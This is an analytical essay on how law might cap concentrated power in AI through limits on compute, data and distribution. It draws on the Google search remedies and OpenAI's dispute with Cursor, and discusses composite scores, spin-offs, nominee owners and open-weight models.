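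Chips that belong to governments need to be treated separately. Epoch's figure for China covers sales to companies based there, so it does not measure how many chips the Chinese state owns. A rule could count all the companies a government can direct as one owner. Even if Beijing could direct every Chinese company, their combined share would still be far below 20 per cent, though Epoch's figure excludes chips they rent abroad.

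The American government could have more difficulty with such a rule. Under Sanders's June bill, a public fund would hold half the votes in the AI businesses of companies that own about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. Congress could exempt the fund, but the rule would then have the same weakness as Henry VII's law on retainers, which reduced everyone's power except the king's. A national cap also cannot limit what foreign governments own, and could at most be part of a treaty that did.

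### Why the volume of data is a poor marker

Data is much harder to cap than compute, because one company can use a text without stopping others from using it. The amount of data a company holds does little to distinguish the largest developers, because their models all learn from much of the same material. Meta and DeepSeek, for example, trained Llama 3.1 and V3 on almost the same amount of text. A volume threshold would treat the two companies almost alike, although Meta can also observe what people do on Facebook and Instagram every day.

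Volume is also easy to manipulate. A developer could get below a threshold by deleting duplicates, without losing anything useful, and another could exceed it by having a model write a trillion tokens of mediocre text. And a small collection can be far more valuable than a large one, as DeepSeek's success with distillation showed.

Exclusive licences are a better marker, because they prevent other developers from using the same data. Suppose a publisher owns the only complete archive of a country's medical case reports. If one developer buys the sole right to train on it, competitors can't license it at any price. A law could prohibit such licences for any developer above a certain size, and a regulator could check compliance by reading contracts.

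A rich developer might respond to a ban on exclusive data licences by buying the publisher. It could also accept a non-exclusive licence at a price nobody else can afford, which would have much the same effect as exclusivity without breaking the rule. The ban therefore works best alongside limits on takeovers, and it does not cover data that a company collects from its own users.

Continuing access to users is probably the most important of the three advantages. Users reveal what they want to know, which answers they reject and how they rephrase a question after a bad answer. A competitor can't copy this information from the internet, and the company with the most users gets more of it every day.

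A draft rule for data could apply to any company that receives more than 30 per cent of the questions people in a country put to search engines and general-purpose AI assistants. Such a company would have to share some of the resulting data with competitors. The rule would almost certainly cover Google in the United States, where Google receives about 90 per cent of search queries and Microsoft's Bing receives 6 per cent.

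The rule might also cover OpenAI, depending on what counts as a question. In 2025, Google handled about 14 billion searches a day worldwide, while ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion prompts a day. An industry analysis classed only 38 million of those prompts as similar to searches. ChatGPT's share of the two services' combined total is about 0.3 per cent if only those 38 million count, and about 15 per cent if every prompt does. Even an accurate count could be misleading, because a prompt may be a three-word query or a request to rewrite a whole contract.

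### The Google search remedies

The American case against Google is the best recent test of mandatory data sharing. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising through exclusive distribution agreements. The remedies followed from that conduct, so Google's size alone would not have triggered them. But a structural rule requiring data sharing would raise the same practical questions.

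In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but required it to share part of its search index and some user data with "Qualified Competitors", and to supply them with search results and advertisements. His *Memorandum Opinion* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), issued with the final judgment that December, explains the detailed terms. The terms cover companies that make AI assistants, because he wanted to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to generative AI.

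The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, thought Mehta's September decision weakened the data remedies too much. Its commentary in Tech Policy Press, *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*, noted that competitors would receive a list of the web pages in Google's index only once, and without Google's measures of how popular or reliable each page was.

Compiling the list of addresses for a search index costs much less than deciding which pages to visit and how often to return, and then storing what they contain. Google can do this better than its competitors because its users constantly show it which pages matter. A single list of when Google last visited each page would not show competitors how often it returns.

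User data also becomes outdated. Google has said that 15 per cent of each day's queries are new to it, which is about 2 billion of its 14 billion daily searches. It also collects as much user data in 13 months as Bing does in 17 years. Under the September plan, competitors were to receive user data at least twice, with a limit on the total number of transfers. A competitor that received it every six months could learn about some new queries half a year late.

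A similar duty under the EU's Digital Markets Act has also disappointed. Critics have called even quarterly data from Google useless, and few competitors seem to buy it. A structural rule for data would probably have to require the company to supply it regularly, perhaps daily, and specify which signals it must include.

More frequent sharing would increase the risk to privacy. Mehta required recipients to meet security standards, accept audits, show that they planned to compete, and requalify every year. He preferred this to investigating suspicious companies later, because by then the harm might already have happened. The privacy concern would be greater for conversations with AI assistants, since people write about their illnesses, debts and marriages at greater length there than in a search box.

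The remedies could also strengthen another powerful company. Mehta named OpenAI among the established competitors that should have no trouble qualifying again. A court trying to weaken Google's monopoly may reasonably accept that risk, but a general law against concentrated power should probably exclude recipients already above its limits for compute or distribution.

Carrying out the remedies has been slow. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that in October 2026, nearly a year after the final judgment, the judge said he was concerned that preparations were still delayed. In November, the experts overseeing the remedies told him that Google could supply results to AI companies while preventing "grounding", the use of search results to support a chatbot's answers. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) describes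 this as support for including AI companies. But a ban on grounding would rule out one of the main ways AI assistants use search results.

### Users and default settings

The number of users is the simplest measure of distribution. Epoch estimates that OpenAI has around one billion worldwide, so a threshold of 500 million would cover it. The threshold would also cover Google and Meta if the rule counted users of their existing services.

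A large audience doesn't necessarily give a company much power over the people in it. Someone who uses three assistants counts as a user of each and can drop any of them. A user count can also miss a developer that mainly supplies other businesses. If a programmer uses Anthropic's Claude through another company's coding tool, she may not appear in Anthropic's user figures, even if she relies on Claude all day.

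Default placement measures a developer's ability to reach people who haven't chosen an assistant. A rule could cover any assistant that comes preset on more than half of a country's phones or browsers. Regulators could check this by reviewing contracts and a sample of new devices. Google pays companies such as Apple, Samsung and Mozilla tens of billions of dollars a year for search defaults, and could use similar deals to promote an AI assistant.

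Mehta barred exclusive agreements but let the payments continue. He expected AI companies to put pressure on Google, and he worried about harming the companies that receive the money. Default contracts are now limited to one year (Sharma, 2026, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*), but Google can still outbid smaller competitors every year. Federal enforcers have asked an appeals court to reverse Mehta's decision on payments (MediaPost, 2026, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*). State governments also want a ban, warning that Google could otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults" with the gains from its past conduct (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

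A default-placement rule would fit Google much better than OpenAI, because ChatGPT became popular largely without being preset on people's phones. Measures based on users or defaults also don't count the businesses that have built products on a developer's model, which may lose customers within days if the developer withdraws it.

### OpenAI and Cursor

The number of businesses that depend on a developer is the most direct measure of this kind of power. A draft rule could cover a developer if at least 1,000 businesses get more than half of the AI output they use or sell from its models. The developer would have to give those businesses a year's notice before ending their service, except in a security emergency. OpenAI and Anthropic are the companies most likely to meet this test, but to check, a regulator would need confidential records from them, their customers and the cloud providers that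 resell their models.

OpenAI's dispute with Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, shows why the rule has to measure dependence and not just count customers. SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide any new models before then. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

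OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It says that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

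Truell also said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic. Cursor already offered Claude and its own models, and customers could connect their own OpenAI accounts. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) points out that connecting an account would not work for several features, including autocomplete and background agents. Even so, Cursor would not count as a dependant under the draft. A small company that used OpenAI for 90 per cent of its traffic would count, and eleven weeks' notice could ruin it.

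When the deadline arrived, OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of cutting it off. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the tool will also get the more capable GPT-6 models, with stronger protections for how SpaceX may use them. Neither company disclosed the price.

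The companies have not explained why OpenAI changed its mind. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX may hope OpenAI will rent its data centres. If the guesses are right, OpenAI had less freedom to cut off a large customer than its August announcement suggested. A start-up with no data centres to offer would have had much less influence.

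A duty to keep supplying customers could also prevent a developer from cutting off a customer that misuses a dangerous model. OpenAI had a plausible reason to distrust SpaceX, but it also stood to gain if Cursor's users switched, because it recommended its own coding extension as one of the alternatives. A regulator would find it hard to tell which motive mattered more. A notice period with a narrow security exception avoids most of the inquiry into motives, because it applies whatever the developer's reasons were.

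### A composite score

A legislature could combine compute, data and distribution in one score instead of setting three separate limits, much as bank regulators score systemic banks. Academics have proposed a similar measure, the AI Power Disparity Index, to track how power over AI changes. It would cover an actor's resources, its means of influencing others, and what those others would lose by refusing. The academics suggest settling the details through several rounds of consultation with experts, companies and the public.

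That approach suits a tool for monitoring. A legal threshold is more demanding, because the choice of weights then decides whom the law restricts. Suppose three invented companies have scores out of 100 for each resource, and the law covers any company with an overall score above 40:

| | Cloud company | Chatbot developer | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 70 | 20 | 25 |
| Data | 10 | 50 | 20 |
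| Distribution | 25 | 60 | 70 |
| Overall, with equal weights | 35 | 43.3 | 38.3 |
| Overall, with half the weight on compute | 43.8 | 37.5 | 35 |
| Overall, with half the weight on distribution | 32.5 | 47.5 | 46.3 |

With equal weights, the law covers only the chatbot developer. If compute gets half the weight and the other two resources get a quarter each, it covers only the cloud company. If distribution gets half, it covers the chatbot developer and the model supplier. The companies' resources are the same in all three cases and only the weights differ, so each company would lobby for a formula that gave more weight to the resources it lacked.

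A regulator could restrict only companies that exceed the threshold under every reasonable set of weights. In the example, this would exempt all three.

Averages can also miss the most dangerous cases. A company that owned all the world's AI chips but had no users or data would score only 33 with equal weights, so the law would not cover it, even though everyone else would need its permission to train a model. This is a strong reason to keep a separate limit on each resource, and to use a composite score only to choose which companies just below those limits to examine more closely.

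### Spin-offs and nominee owners

A company above a limit could move some of its resources into a new company. Suppose cloud company A moves 15 of its 30 units to a spin-off called N and gives its own shareholders the shares in N. Neither company now owns more than 20 units. But if A leases all of N's chips back under a long contract, it still uses as much compute as before. The Delaware, Lackawanna & Western's coal company likewise had its own shares but little independence.

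Counting leased chips toward the tenant's total would deal with this version of the spin-off, because A would still have 30 units. But if N has independent managers and rents its chips to whoever pays most, A has become less powerful, and the rule should treat the spin-off as compliance. Regulators would have to look at contracts and shared managers to tell the two cases apart, so they would still face some of the arguments about control that bank regulators face.

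Nominee owners, who hold property for somebody else, are harder to detect. A company could guarantee a loan to an investment fund, which would then buy chips and let the company decide how to use them. Some ordinary arrangements already look similar. Epoch notes that outside investors partly own some of xAI's data centres and will partly own Hyperion, a large site that Meta is building. There is no cap to evade yet, and most such investors are investing for a return.

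Chips have one advantage over shares for a regulator trying to find the person in control, because deciding which programs run on them leaves records. A rule could therefore count chips as held by whoever can schedule work on them or shut them down, as well as by the registered owner.

In distribution, the equivalent of a nominee is an app that runs another company's model under its own brand. Ten such apps with 60 million users each could give a developer access to 600 million people, though none would cross a threshold of 500 million. The draft on dependants would count the ten businesses behind the apps, but its threshold is 1,000 businesses, so it would miss a developer with a few very large customers. Counting the users those businesses serve would fix this.

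### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish the parameters, or weights, of their models, so anyone with enough compute can run a copy. These open-weight models reduce a developer's power over its customers, because the developer cannot withdraw copies they have downloaded. If Cursor had relied on such a model, the developer could not have cut off its access after a change of ownership. The rule on dependants should therefore leave out businesses that could continue with their own copies.

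A general exemption for open-weight developers would be too generous, because a company could qualify by publishing last year's model while selling its best one only through its own service. Businesses that have kept up with each new release may also find an old copy inadequate once their competitors have something better. OpenAI's refusal to give Cursor future models was therefore a serious threat even before the cutoff date.

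Publishing a model does not disperse the chips needed to run it. Many businesses would rent those chips from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, whose clouds already offer open-weight models, and the cloud company could raise prices or end the service. Reflection AI develops open models but depends on SpaceX for compute. If open-weight models become more popular, rules on dependants may matter less for developers, and a cap on chips may matter more.
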